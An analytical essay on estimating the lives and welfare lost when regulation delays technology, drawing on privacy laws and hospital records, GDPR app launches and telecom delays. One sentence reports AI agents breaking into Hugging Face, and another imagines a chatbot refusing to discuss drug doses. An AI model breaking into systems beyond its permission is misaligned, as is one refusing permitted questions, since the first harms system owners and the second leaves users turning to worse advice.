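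To get around this, Miller and Tucker used two instrumental variables for the laws themselves. One was the share of residents who had joined the national Do Not Call list, which blocks telemarketing, and the other was states' resistance to Real ID, a federal scheme for standardising driving licences. People who dislike sales calls may also want their medical records kept private, but there is little reason to expect their local hospitals to have unusually small computer budgets. With these instruments, the estimated effect of privacy laws on adoption changed from slightly positive to strongly negative.

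However, the instruments were weak. The F-statistic, a standard measure of how well they predicted which states had privacy laws, was 2.98 in the draft, and economists usually want at least 10. Weak instruments can produce erratic estimates and misleading margins of error. The main result was also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard.

Miller and Tucker also tested whether privacy laws affected sales of software that monitors patients in intensive care. Data from this software rarely leave the ward, so the laws should not affect its sales if they matter only because they obstruct data exchange. The estimated effect was about half as large as for EMRs and not statistically significant, which is mildly reassuring. But the margin of error included both no effect and the full effect found for EMRs, so the test could provide only weak evidence.

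Any estimate of deaths also depends on what "24 per cent" means. Adoption could have fallen by 24 per cent, for example from 50 per cent of hospitals to 38 per cent, or by 24 percentage points, from 50 per cent to 26 per cent. The draft's main coefficient converts to about 24 percentage points for an average hospital, which suggests the larger fall.

### From hospital software to newborn deaths

Miller and Tucker's second paper, *Can Health Care Information Technology Save Babies?* (2011), is about neonatal deaths, those in the first 28 days of life. About 18,000 American babies a year were dying at this age. High-risk pregnancies account for more than 70 per cent of fetal and neonatal deaths, and doctors managing these pregnancies need a reliable series of scans and measurements. If twins share a placenta, for example, one may take blood from the other, so doctors have to check for signs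 of this every week. Paper files make this monitoring harder. In one network of prenatal clinics, electronic records reduced the share of missing charts from 16 to 2 per cent.

Birth and death certificates cover every baby born in the country, so the study did not depend on who chose to take part. Miller and Tucker calculated the neonatal death rate and the share of births in hospitals with a working EMR for each of 2,525 counties in each year from 1995 to 2006. They then compared each county with itself over time, removing the national trend and adjusting for mothers' backgrounds, medical risks and hospital resources.

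Miller and Tucker estimated that there were 16 fewer neonatal deaths per 100,000 births for every increase of 10 percentage points in the share of births in hospitals with a basic EMR. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 29. They chose 16 as a cautious figure over an estimate of 26, which did not separate basic EMRs from systems with extra features.

The pattern of deaths is the best evidence that the software itself helped. Deaths from complications around birth fell as EMRs spread, but deaths from birth defects, accidents and sudden infant death syndrome, which better records are unlikely to prevent, did not clearly fall. Babies whose mothers had received no prenatal care, and so had no earlier records to consult, did not clearly benefit either. If EMRs had simply spread in counties where families were becoming healthier, deaths from these other causes would probably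 have fallen too.

These checks would not detect every problem. A hospital that buys an EMR may also hire a specialist in difficult pregnancies or tighten its procedures, and those changes would save the same babies. Miller and Tucker adjusted for staffing and for whether a hospital had a neonatal intensive care unit, but the number of doctors and nurses does not measure their skill.

### Privacy laws as an instrument

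Richer hospitals are more likely to buy new tools, which could make EMRs look more effective than they are. EMRs could also look less effective than they are if hospitals buy them when they start taking riskier pregnancies, just as their death rates rise. Miller and Tucker therefore used state privacy laws as an instrument. Their earlier paper had found that the laws discouraged adoption, and a legislature's views on medical privacy should have little to do with how many babies die in a particular county.

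This approach rests on two assumptions. The first is that the privacy laws changed adoption of electronic medical records (EMRs), and they fairly clearly did. A rule on disclosure reduced the share of births covered by EMRs by about five percentage points in a typical county, though further analysis found the reduction only in counties with four or more hospitals. That fits the network explanation, because a hospital with few neighbours has less use for exchanging records.

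The analysis also assumes that the laws affect newborn deaths only through EMRs, which is harder to defend. A law that stops hospitals from exchanging electronic records may also delay a fax or a telephone call about a woman in labour. If babies died because of that delay, the analysis would wrongly attribute their deaths to the lack of an EMR. The law might also make women more willing to tell doctors about drug use or an infection, which could save some babies and hide part of the benefit of EMRs. Miller and Tucker ran the usual statistical tests of their instruments and found no evidence of a problem, but such tests assume that at least one instrument is valid. Their instruments were mostly versions of the same disclosure laws, so a flaw in one could easily affect the rest.

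The result is far too large to believe. The instrumental-variable estimate implies that going from no EMRs to full coverage would prevent 43.4 deaths per 1,000 births, but the average county had only 5.21 deaths per 1,000 to begin with. By the same estimate, a 10-point rise in coverage would prevent 434 deaths per 100,000 births. Miller and Tucker reported a confidence interval of 7 to 80 per 100,000 for a 10-point rise, but it should run from about 70 to 800 if converted in the same way as their figure of 16.

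The implied effect of the laws is equally hard to believe. If a disclosure rule reduces coverage by five percentage points, and each point prevents as many deaths as the instrumental-variable estimate implies, the rule would cause about 217 extra deaths per 100,000 births, a rise of more than 40 per cent in a typical county. Eleven states began requiring patients' authorization for disclosure during the study, and someone would surely have noticed such a jump in newborn deaths.

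Miller and Tucker warned against using the exact figure for predictions and took it only as support for the direction of their main result. When they used the disclosure law alone, in counties with more than three hospitals, the estimate fell to 4.7 deaths per 1,000 births for full coverage and was no longer statistically significant. They also found that EMRs helped black babies much more than white babies, but this result depends on the same instrument. Without it, the estimated benefits for the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

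The figure of 16 deaths per 100,000 comes from comparing counties as they adopted EMRs, and does not use the privacy laws. The privacy-law instrument therefore does little to make the figure more reliable, although someone who has read only the paper's abstract could easily think it does.

### From a law to a number of deaths

The United States had about 4 million births a year during the study. If privacy laws kept the share of births in hospitals with EMRs 10 percentage points lower, the estimate implies 16 extra deaths per 100,000 births, or about 640 a year. With the 3,628,934 births that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recorded for 2024, the total would be about 580.

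The 10-point shortfall is only an illustration. In 2005, 41 per cent of the hospitals in Miller and Tucker's first study had EMRs, and 56 per cent were in states with privacy laws. If the laws cut adoption in those states by 24 per cent, the national shortfall was about 6.4 points. If they cut it by 24 percentage points, the shortfall was about 13.4 points. The second study, which averaged over earlier years when few hospitals had EMRs, suggests a much smaller effect. It found that disclosure rules reduced adoption by five points in a typical county that had one, and 73 per cent of its observations came from places with such a rule.

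| Assumed effect of the laws | National shortfall in EMR coverage | Implied extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10 points | 640 |
| First study, 24 per cent of adoption | 6.4 points | 410 |
| First study, 24 percentage points | 13.4 points | 860 |
| Second study, 5 points where a rule exists | 3.7 points | 230 |

All four rows use the central estimate of 16 deaths per 100,000 births. The confidence interval around that estimate gives a range of about 100 to 1,200 deaths a year for a 10-point shortfall.

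These would be deaths for each year the shortfall lasted, and it was temporary. In 2009 Congress set aside $19.2 billion to encourage the use of EMRs, and *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* reports that more than 95 per cent of non-federal general hospitals had certified software by 2017. State privacy laws seem to have only delayed most purchases. If a 10-point shortfall had closed steadily over ten years, the total would be about 3,200 deaths.

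### What happened when nearly every hospital had the software

The spread of EMRs after 2009 provides a rough test of the estimate. Extended to full adoption, the estimate implies 160 fewer deaths per 100,000 births, almost a third of the average county's rate of 521. By 2006, 38 per cent of the hospitals in the second study had an EMR, so a rise to 95 per cent should have prevented about 91 deaths per 100,000 births.

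CDC's *Infant Mortality by Age at Death in the United States, 2016* puts the national rate at 442 per 100,000 in 2007 and 388 in 2016. That fall of 54 is about three-fifths of what the estimate predicts for EMRs alone. CDC reported in June 2026 that the rate was 366 in 2024, so the fall over 17 years was still only 76. For the prediction to be right, EMRs would have to account for the entire improvement while something else pushed deaths up. The true effect is more likely to be well below 16. The bottom of the confidence interval predicts a fall of about 14 per 100,000, which fits easily with the national figures.

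One reason may be that the original analysis appears to have given small counties as much weight as large ones. The average rate across counties was 521, compared with 458 for the country as a whole, because small counties had higher death rates. Any benefit could be much smaller in the big city hospitals where many babies are born than in rural counties with few specialists. Hospitals that adopted early may also have used the software better than those that bought it later for the subsidy.

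Studies of older patients have found less benefit. *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality* (Agha, 2014) analysed 2.5 million hospital admissions from 1998 to 2005 under Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Adoption had little effect on deaths, harmful drug reactions or readmissions, and billed charges rose by 1.3 per cent. An earlier version, in Agha's *Essays on Health Economics and Technology Adoption* (2011), estimates that mortality fell by 0.03 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.30.

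Miller and Tucker's estimate for full adoption, a fall of 1.6 deaths per 1,000 births or 0.16 percentage points, is well inside that interval, so Agha's result does not rule out a fall of that size. But older hospital patients die much more often than newborns, so if EMRs had reduced their deaths by almost a third, Agha would have detected the drop. Agha also allowed each state to follow its own trend, which removes some explanations that Miller and Tucker's method leaves open, such as a state improving its maternity services while its hospitals were buying software.

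Freedman, Lin and Prince (2018), in *Information Technology and Patient Health*, point out that most of the disappointing results come from Medicare patients and that Miller and Tucker's study of infants is the exception. Newborns may benefit more. *Health Information Technology and Patient Outcomes*, another Medicare study, found lower mortality among the most complex patients. High-risk pregnancies are similarly complex, because several specialists need the same information.

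The benefits may also take time to appear. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (2018) used data from 2008 to 2013. Each function a hospital had at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher, but the rate fell by 0.09 points as those functions matured. *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers*, a review of the medical and economic research, describes the benefits as real but modest so far, slow to appear and very uneven. If that is right, a law that delays adoption also delays a difficult period of installation, and most of the deaths caused by the delay occur in later years.

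All this also affects the cost of saving a life, which Miller and Tucker put at $531,000. They estimated that an EMR costs about $30,000 per hospital bed per year, and they counted only the 12.1 per cent of beds that they attributed to women giving birth. They divided the resulting national cost of $3.4 billion a year by the 6,400 babies whom full adoption would save each year. But a hospital can't buy an EMR for its maternity ward alone, so it pays for the other beds whether or not their patients benefit. If the software did nothing for those patients, the full $28 billion a year for all beds would count towards saving the babies, and each life saved would cost about $4.4 million. That is still below the $7 million that Miller and Tucker cite as a typical value of a statistical life, but the cost would exceed $7 million if full adoption saved only half as many babies.

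### Consent rules that came with money

Hospitals usually need someone to organise the electronic exchange of records. A health information exchange is a service that passes records between hospitals and clinics that are not otherwise connected. In the late 2000s, many states passed laws to fund these exchanges, protect patients' privacy, or both. Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) compared the effects of these laws in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*.

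Privacy rules alone reduced the number of exchanges, both planned and working, which agrees with Miller and Tucker. But among states that offered incentives, only those that also required patients' consent had a measurable net increase in working exchanges. In *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, Simmons (2016) puts that increase at 11 per cent, using data from 2004 to 2009.

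The two sets of results are compatible because the laws did different things. Miller and Tucker studied general limits on disclosure, which made exchanging records more expensive and gave hospitals nothing in return. The successful laws in the later study funded an exchange and set the conditions for using it. Hospitals in those states had help with the cost of asking for consent and could tell patients that nobody would share their records without permission. Exchanges there reported fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns, as one would expect if the consent rule had reassured people.

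The outcomes also differed. A hospital can decide to buy an EMR on its own, whereas an exchange needs many organisations to cooperate, and a few patients' groups or nervous hospital lawyers might be enough to stop it. Privacy protection could therefore matter more for an exchange than for a hospital's own software. A working exchange may carry few records if most patients never sign up, so an 11 per cent increase in exchanges does not mean 11 per cent more information reached doctors.

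The combined laws may also have passed in states where hospitals and patients already agreed on what they wanted, and these states might have built exchanges without a consent rule. Only some of the 25 states with legislation used the combination, so a few such states could create a misleading pattern. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that all privacy laws have the same effect, since removing the consent rule from a funded exchange might have meant losing the exchange too.

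### What patients do when they don't trust the record

Privacy rules may also improve care directly, by making patients more willing to talk. In a survey that Miller and Tucker cite, 65 per cent of people were concerned that computerised records would lead others to hide sensitive but necessary information from their doctors. Patients had reason to worry about snooping, since employees of New York-Presbyterian Hospital made 1,500 unauthorised attempts to look at one famous athlete's records.

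The clearest evidence that fear keeps people away from care comes from mental health. *Patient Privacy Perspectives on Health Information Exchange in a Mental Health Context* cites a meta-analysis in which fear of stigma had a small to moderate negative effect on seeking help. Concern about disclosure was the most common reason people gave for avoiding care. Other research suggests how a rule might help. *Patients' support for health information exchange*, a literature review, found that patients want to be consulted before anyone shares their records. *The Impacts of the Perceived Transparency of Privacy Policies* recommends telling patients what an exchange collects, who will receive it and how they can limit its use.

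This evidence doesn't show how many lives a privacy law saves. Most of it is about what patients say they feel or would do, and a person who worries about disclosure may still see a doctor when seriously ill. But the calculation of 640 deaths implicitly assumes that greater trust saves no lives, which is unlikely to be true for pregnant women with an addiction, HIV or a violent partner, who have a lot to lose from a leak and whose babies are at higher risk. A better test would compare the change in newborn deaths after states passed a privacy law with the change in other states over the same years. This would measure the net effect of any harm from slower adoption and any benefit from greater trust.

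### Owning the software and sharing the records

Nearly every hospital now has an EMR, so a privacy rule can no longer do much to slow adoption. It can still affect interoperability, the ability of different providers' systems to exchange and use records. Interoperability lagged well behind adoption in the period Miller and Tucker studied. In a 2009 survey, 56 per cent of hospitals with EMRs shared data with other hospitals in the same group, but only 18 per cent did so with hospitals outside it.

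Commercial interests, as well as privacy law, were an obstacle to sharing records. A hospital may prefer to keep its patients' records to itself because easily moved records make it easier for patients to go to a competitor, and a software company may charge heavily for connections to a rival's product. Congress banned such "information blocking" in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the detailed federal rules took effect in April 2021. The rules generally prohibit practices that interfere with access to electronic health information or its exchange, but they include exceptions for privacy. A hospital can still decline to share a record if state law requires the patient's consent and the patient has not given it.

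The ban changes the incentives that made hospitals cautious about research under HIPAA. A hospital that refuses to send records to another doctor now needs a legal reason. State consent laws can provide one, so they may matter more today to the exchange of records than to software sales.

Researchers know much less about the benefits of exchanging health information than about those of EMRs. *Impact of Provider Health Information Exchange Services on Patient Utilization*, a 2025 study from Colorado, says earlier evidence came largely from surveys in which doctors and nurses reported fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions. It also says nobody had studied the direct effect of exchange on insurance claims. An estimate of what patients lose today because of privacy law would have to start with the benefits of exchange, because the figure of 16 deaths per 100,000 births measures the benefit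 of having an EMR, not of connecting it to others.

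## The missing comparison: what would have happened without the rule

State privacy laws probably delayed hospitals' purchases of electronic records software, but nearly every hospital had it by 2017. To measure what was lost through the delay, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the laws. Comparing states helps, but states do not pass laws at random, and a privacy law can also change how much patients trust their doctors. Even with a good comparison, the estimate can change severalfold depending on whether use later caught up, what people used in the meantime, and whether something else would have held the technology back anyway.

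### Late or lost

Suppose a diagnostic tool prevents one death for every 1,000 uses. Without restriction, its use would rise evenly from zero to 100,000 a year over ten years and then level off. A rule delays its launch by two years.

If adoption then proceeds at the original pace, the curve shifts two years later. For most of the period hospitals use the tool 20,000 fewer times a year than they would have, and they reach 100,000 uses a year in year 12 instead of year 10. The total loss is 200,000 uses, equal to two years at the full rate, and 200 people die who would have lived.

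But hospitals may adopt the tool faster once they can, because they have had two years to read about it. Suppose use returns to its original path by year five. Over those five years, hospitals would use the tool 75,000 times with the rule, compared with 125,000 times without it. The loss is then 50,000 uses, or 50 deaths.

| Counting up to the end of | Uses lost if the whole curve shifts | Uses lost if use catches up by year five |
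|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Year 3 | 40,000 | 36,700 |
| Year 5 | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Year 12 | 200,000 | 50,000 |

A year after the launch, the running totals are almost the same even though the final losses differ by a factor of four, so the speed of adoption is a better early sign. If use is catching up, it grows by about 16,700 a year, compared with 10,000 on the original path. Researchers can test for this by comparing growth after the launch with growth at the same stage in a place that never had the rule. The tool may also have become cheaper or better during the delay, which would speed up adoption everywhere, so they should check whether growth accelerated in the other place at the same time.

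Counting uses also treats all patients alike. The benefit of a missed sepsis alert is lost for good, because within days the patient has recovered or died. Someone who misses a scan for a slow disease may still benefit from having it two years later. Hospitals might then work through a backlog, which would raise use above its original path for a while and could bring the final loss below 50,000.

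### What people use instead

The figure of one death averted per 1,000 uses compares the tool with nothing, but patients who can't have it usually get something else, such as an older test. Suppose that, of the 50,000 patients who miss out in the catch-up case, 20,000 get an older test that averts half as many deaths, and 5,000 get the new tool anyway from a clinic abroad. The older test saves ten of the 50 people the tool would have saved, and the foreign clinic saves five, so 35 people die because of the rule.

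A substitute can also be worse than nothing. If a chatbot refuses to discuss drug doses and the user follows bad advice from a web forum instead, counting unanswered questions understates the harm done by the refusal.

Evasion of a rule is hard to measure because people hide it. A hospital that blocks a chatbot may record no use on its network while its doctors consult it on their phones. Some Italians similarly used virtual private networks to get round their country's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Evasion means that less of the benefit is lost, but it can cause new harms, for instance when a doctor types patient details into a personal account that the hospital cannot monitor. Anonymous staff surveys would give a better estimate of actual use than the hospital's logs.

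Researchers can look for substitution by checking whether sales of the nearest alternatives jump when a rule takes effect. They can also avoid much of the problem by measuring outcomes for everyone, whatever people used, as Miller and Tucker did with newborn deaths. Their county death rates already reflect anything that hospitals without electronic records did instead, such as keeping better paper files, so subtracting the value of substitutes from their estimate would count it twice. Researchers do need to subtract that value from an estimate based on a laboratory test of accuracy, because the test doesn't capture what people would use instead.

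### When something else is in the way

Little is lost through a restriction if another obstacle would have stopped people from using the technology anyway. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the speed of AI progress will. In its medical example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still need clinical trials, which take years. If promising drugs are already queuing for trials, a rule that delays the discovery software by six months may not delay any treatment.

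US health care has several obstacles of this kind, which the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates new health technologies, described in its October 2026 report *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*. According to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), the report found that AI has spread fastest in administrative work such as billing and claims. In clinical care, buyers lack agreed standards for telling which tools work, liability for mistakes is unclear, and hospitals would have to reorganise their work. PHTI considers payment perhaps the most important barrier. Most American doctors and hospitals charge a fee for each service. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) explains that this discourages them from investing in tools that reduce visits or procedures. They also have few ways to charge for a service that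 AI performs.

Tools that fit the payment system have reached clinics without delay. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, are popular with doctors and also tend to raise bills. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) describes PHTI's evidence from clinics and emergency departments where, after they began using AI scribes, visits billed at the highest level of complexity rose by 5 per cent and billing rose by $1,004 a month per doctor. Much of that money is a transfer from insurers and patients to hospitals, so the popularity of scribes is weak evidence of their value to society.

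If payment rules would have limited the diagnostic tool to 20,000 uses a year anyway, a two-year delay that shifts the whole curve loses only 40,000 uses instead of 200,000. If insurers would not have paid for the tool before year two, and nobody would have used it without that payment, the delay loses no uses.

Studying obstacles one at a time can hide the harm they do together. Suppose a tool needs both a regulator's approval and an insurer's agreement to pay, and has neither. Removing either obstacle alone would add no uses, so a researcher who studied them separately would conclude that each was harmless. Removing both might add 100,000 uses a year. The approval rule does little harm only as long as the payment problem lasts, and that may be changing. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that guaranteed reimbursement could increase the adoption of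 AI devices. If it does, an unchanged approval rule that blocked almost no uses in 2025 could begin to block many.

The obstacles also affect one another. Insurers have little reason to set a price for a tool that no hospital may use, and hospitals won't reorganise a ward around it. In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the slow spread of AI in high-stakes fields to safety concerns. If a regulator's caution is one reason organisations are slow to adopt AI, an estimate that treats their slowness as an independent obstacle will understate the loss caused by that caution.

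To separate the effects of regulation and payment, we need to compare cases that differ in only one of them. Administrative and clinical AI differ in both. PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, told Owens that administrative uses "are not regulated, and they can make money for the entities that adopt them", and either difference could explain why they spread so fast. A better test would compare two groups of FDA-cleared devices, one with guaranteed payment and one without. If only the first group spreads, payment was the main obstacle for the second, and faster clearance would have helped its patients little.

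Some obstacles would remain even if both regulation and payment changed. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*, cites a Google Cloud executive who blames unpredictable costs and technical complexity for the difficulty of expanding pilot projects. Google sells services to healthcare organisations, so it has an interest in describing this as an engineering problem. Yet Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81 per cent of physicians had adopted AI in some form. The barriers therefore affect some uses far more than others, and an average for "medical AI" would be a poor counterfactual for any particular tool.

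### Products nobody launched

All these calculations start with an existing tool. A rule can also deter a developer from making one, which leaves no sales figures or trial results to work from. The best attempt to value such missing products concerns mobile apps and the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. The law gave app developers new duties and made it harder to earn money from targeted advertising.

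Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but they had accounted for only about 3.3 per cent of use. The number of new apps each quarter also fell by 47.2 per cent. This fall could matter much more than the disappearances, because some of the apps that were never launched might have become very popular.

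To judge how good the missing apps would have been, Janßen and colleagues looked at how much people used the new apps that were still released. If developers could predict success perfectly, the law would have deterred only the flops, and each quarter's new apps would have attracted almost as much use as before. If developers had no idea which apps would succeed, a 47 per cent drop in new apps would have reduced their total use by about 47 per cent. Use of new apps fell by 45.3 per cent relative to the number of Android users, so the missing apps seem to have been about as promising as the ones that were released.

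Janßen and colleagues next estimated how easily users could switch to another app. In their demand model, a substitution parameter runs from 0, where apps are no closer substitutes for one another than for having no new app, to 1, where they are perfect substitutes. They estimated it at 0.36. They then removed a random 47.2 per cent of the apps available in mid-2017 and calculated the consumer surplus from the rest. Consumer surplus fell by an average of 32 per cent over 500 random draws.

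That 32 per cent is a long-run figure. It describes a store in which every app was launched after the law, which would take years to happen because a tenth of apps were about four years old or more. It also assumes that launches never recover. They had not recovered by 2020, when about 60,000 new apps appeared each quarter, compared with about 200,000 before the law.

The estimated loss of consumer surplus is sensitive to both main assumptions, about how well developers can predict an app's success and how closely apps substitute for one another. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40.0 per cent, somewhat less than the number of launches, which suggests that developers can predict success a little. A correlation of 0.12 between an app's expected and actual quality would produce this pattern, and it lowers the estimated loss from 32 to 17.5 per cent. If apps are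 much closer substitutes, with a parameter of 0.75, the loss is about 13 per cent even when success is unpredictable. The 17.5 per cent figure looks more believable than the headline 32 per cent because it uses the evidence on successful apps, which the headline figure leaves out.

Janßen and colleagues also compared the loss with the gain in privacy. They put the loss at $28.74 per user per year and the gain at between $1.13 and $11.25. They based the estimate of the gain on two earlier studies of how much intrusive apps cost their users, one of them co-written by a member of the team. With the 17.5 per cent figure, the loss would be about $16, much closer to the top of that range. All these dollar amounts are unreliable because Janßen and colleagues had no reliable way to estimate how users respond to prices. They preferred to rely on the percentages.

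The study's weakest point is that it has no comparison group. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that many of the apps disappeared because of Google's own policy rather than the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and it then began removing old ones for the first time. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared on a single day about two months before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store hardly changed in the first half of 2018.

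Janßen and colleagues pointed out that 29.7 per cent of apps asking for sensitive information disappeared within a quarter of the law taking effect, against 15.6 per cent of other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected such information without a privacy policy, so either the law or Google's removals could explain the difference.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because by late 2018 the number launched each quarter had halved in Apple's store too. The estimated 32 per cent loss of consumer surplus depends on new apps, not on those that disappeared, so the Oxford critique weakens that estimate less than it weakens the claim about exits. However, launches had started to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were preparing for it, but the market may instead have been nearing saturation after years of rapid growth.

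Apps from developers outside the EU may not show what would have happened without the GDPR, because the law applies to any company that handles Europeans' data and many developers sell the same app everywhere. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with between 37.7 and 50 per cent of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. These figures cannot show whether the GDPR had no effect on exits or a similar effect in all seven places.

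Researchers can also ask developers directly. In an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers are good evidence that the law stopped some products. But they leave out developers who had left the business and apps that never got beyond an idea, and they do not show whether anyone would have used the apps.

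The method needs thousands of products, because it infers the quality of the missing ones from data on the others. It would work badly for a type of medical AI with ten suppliers, where the loss might depend on whether one particular company gave up.

### Caution without the rule

Google had its own reasons to remove old and intrusive apps from the Play Store, so the store would have changed after 2017 even without the GDPR. The right comparison is therefore a store with Google's new policies but no GDPR, which would have had fewer apps than the 2017 store.

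The same is true of most precautionary restrictions. If a regulator did not limit a hospital tool, the hospital's lawyers might, and some technology chiefs already hold back AI tools they are free to use. When nobody knows how a court will rule, liability can restrict use more than a regulation would. A regulation that settles who is responsible may then increase use, which would make its forgone benefit negative. Something like this may have happened in the United States, where health information exchanges grew fastest in states that combined a consent requirement with funding.

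An accident can also lead to tighter restrictions than those a government initially chose not to impose. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes how safety took over public debate about AI in September 2026, partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Sinha's count, safety has taken over the debate at least once a year since 2023. Much of that attention fades without producing a rule, so public attention is a poor measure of how much AI use a backlash prevents.

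Even a small chance of a severe backlash can matter. In the earlier example where the tool's use catches up by year five, a two-year delay loses 50,000 uses. Suppose an immediate launch would have carried a 10 per cent chance of an accident that led the government to ban the tool from the start of year six to the end of year eight. Hospitals would have used it 195,000 times in those three years, so the expected loss from a ban is 19,500 uses. If the delay gives the developer time to remove the danger, the net loss falls to 30,500 uses, or about 30 deaths. If the chance of such an accident were 26 per cent, the delay would not reduce expected use at all. Preventing any injuries from the accident would be a further reason to wait.

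Advocates on either side can misuse this argument by imagining a backlash bad enough to justify a delay, or courts careful enough to make rules unnecessary. Evidence about what would have happened without the rule can come from what companies did before it, from places or products it does not cover, and from how governments responded to similar accidents. For example, hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without FDA review, so it is unrealistic to assume that their own caution would always have kept weak tools out.

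The right baseline also depends on the decision. A legislator considering repeal needs to know what companies, courts and hospitals would do without the rule. One considering a shorter delay needs to compare the current delay with the shorter one. If the delay shifts the whole adoption curve, cutting it from two years to one saves 100,000 uses, and quoting the full loss of 200,000 would make the reform look twice as valuable as it is. Others may want a different kind of rule. In KFF's *AI* (2026), Joe Grogan argues that the biggest threat in health-care AI may be the wrong kind of regulation rather than too little. To test that claim, a researcher would have to compare the current rules with a specific alternative, including the harms each would prevent.

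### Which way the errors run

For a product that already exists, most of these mistakes make the loss from caution look larger than it was. Missing products and effects that spill into the comparison group make it look smaller.

| What the estimate leaves out | Usual effect on the estimated loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use that later catches up | Too high | 200 deaths instead of 50 |
| Losses after the study ends | Too low | 80 deaths by year five, out of an eventual 200 |
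| Substitutes and evasion | Too high | 50 deaths instead of 35 |
| Another obstacle | Too high | 200 deaths instead of 40 |
| Products nobody launched | Too low | Apps that disappeared had 3.3% of use, while missing new apps may cost 13 to 32% of consumer surplus |
| Caution or backlash without the rule | Too high | 50 deaths instead of about 30 |
| Effects of the rule on the comparison group | Too low | Apps disappeared at similar rates inside and outside the EU |

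We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A study of one delayed product with a ready substitute will probably overstate the loss, while a study that counts only existing products in a fast-changing market could miss most of it.

Researchers cannot correct an estimate by applying one discount after another, because one discount can change the size of the next. In the diagnostic example, 200,000 uses are lost before any correction. Catching up cuts that loss to a quarter and the payment limit cuts it to a fifth, so multiplying the two gives a loss of 10,000. But when the limit holds use to 20,000 a year, catching up recovers much less. If use grows after the launch at the faster catch-up rate until it reaches the limit, the loss is 32,000, more than three times as much. Researchers therefore need to model the whole path of use with and without the rule, with every obstacle in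 place, before they subtract one from the other.

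## Putting a value on benefits that arrive late

After estimating how much use a rule prevented, researchers have to decide what that use was worth. Revenue understates this value, because people generally buy something only when it is worth more to them than its price, and many AI services are free. Economists have worked on better measures for more than fifty years, often by studying American telephone services and medicines. They have estimated that some delays cost billions of dollars a year, but the largest estimates tend to depend on things nobody observed, such as what the most eager customers would have paid.

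### Telephone services that arrived late

In 1981 AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone network, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to offer voice messaging, an answering service based in the telephone exchange. The FCC feared that AT&T would subsidise the new service out of ordinary telephone bills, and refused to let the company combine it with telephone service. A court order breaking up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering voice messaging until 1988, and they launched it in 1990. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) put the delay at five to seven years and estimated what customers had lost.

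His method can be shown on a graph with the monthly price on the vertical axis and the number of subscribers on the horizontal axis. The demand curve slopes downwards because fewer people subscribe at higher prices. It meets the vertical axis at the price where the last subscriber drops out, which economists call the virtual price. A ban affects customers in the same way as setting the price at that level. When the service sells for less, the consumer surplus is the area below the curve and above the actual price, and a ban removes all of it.

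Suppose 100,000 people subscribe to an AI transcription service at $8 a month, and every extra dollar would drive away 10,000 of them. Nobody would subscribe at $18, so the surplus, meaning what users would be willing to pay beyond the price, is ½ × 100,000 × $10, or $500,000 a month. A two-year delay would cost users $12 million. But the 10,000 keenest users might transcribe for a living and be willing to pay an average of $60, rather than the roughly $17.50 assumed in that calculation. The surplus would then be $925,000 a month, but sales at any price up to $17 would be the same, so a company that has only charged between $6 and $12 can't tell from its sales data which figure is right.

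Hausman used data from 18 states for 1991 to 1994, with prices from $2.80 to $11 a month. Companies may charge more where demand is strong, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. He therefore used prices in other states as an instrumental variable, reasoning that they reflect the national cost of the equipment rather than local demand. He found that a 1 per cent rise in price reduced subscriptions by about 1.6 per cent, and he estimated the surplus at $1.27 billion a year by 1994.

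That figure comes from a curve on which demand never reaches zero, however high the price. A straight demand line through the average price lowers the estimate to $480 million. The economist Ariel Pakes, commenting on the paper, objected that any such calculation depends on a range of prices at which nobody has sold the service. He still found the lower figure convincing. It implies that the customer who valued the service most would have paid only $5 a month more than the average price of $8, which is plausible.

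The mobile telephone estimates are much larger. According to Hausman, companies could have started service in the early 1970s, but the FCC could not decide who should run it, and the first American network opened in 1983, after those in Scandinavia and Japan. He estimated the surplus at $49.8 billion a year with a curved demand line and $24.2 billion with a straight one. He put the loss in 1983 alone at $33.5 billion, assuming that calls would have cost 50 per cent more than in 1994, or $16.7 billion if demand had also been half as strong.

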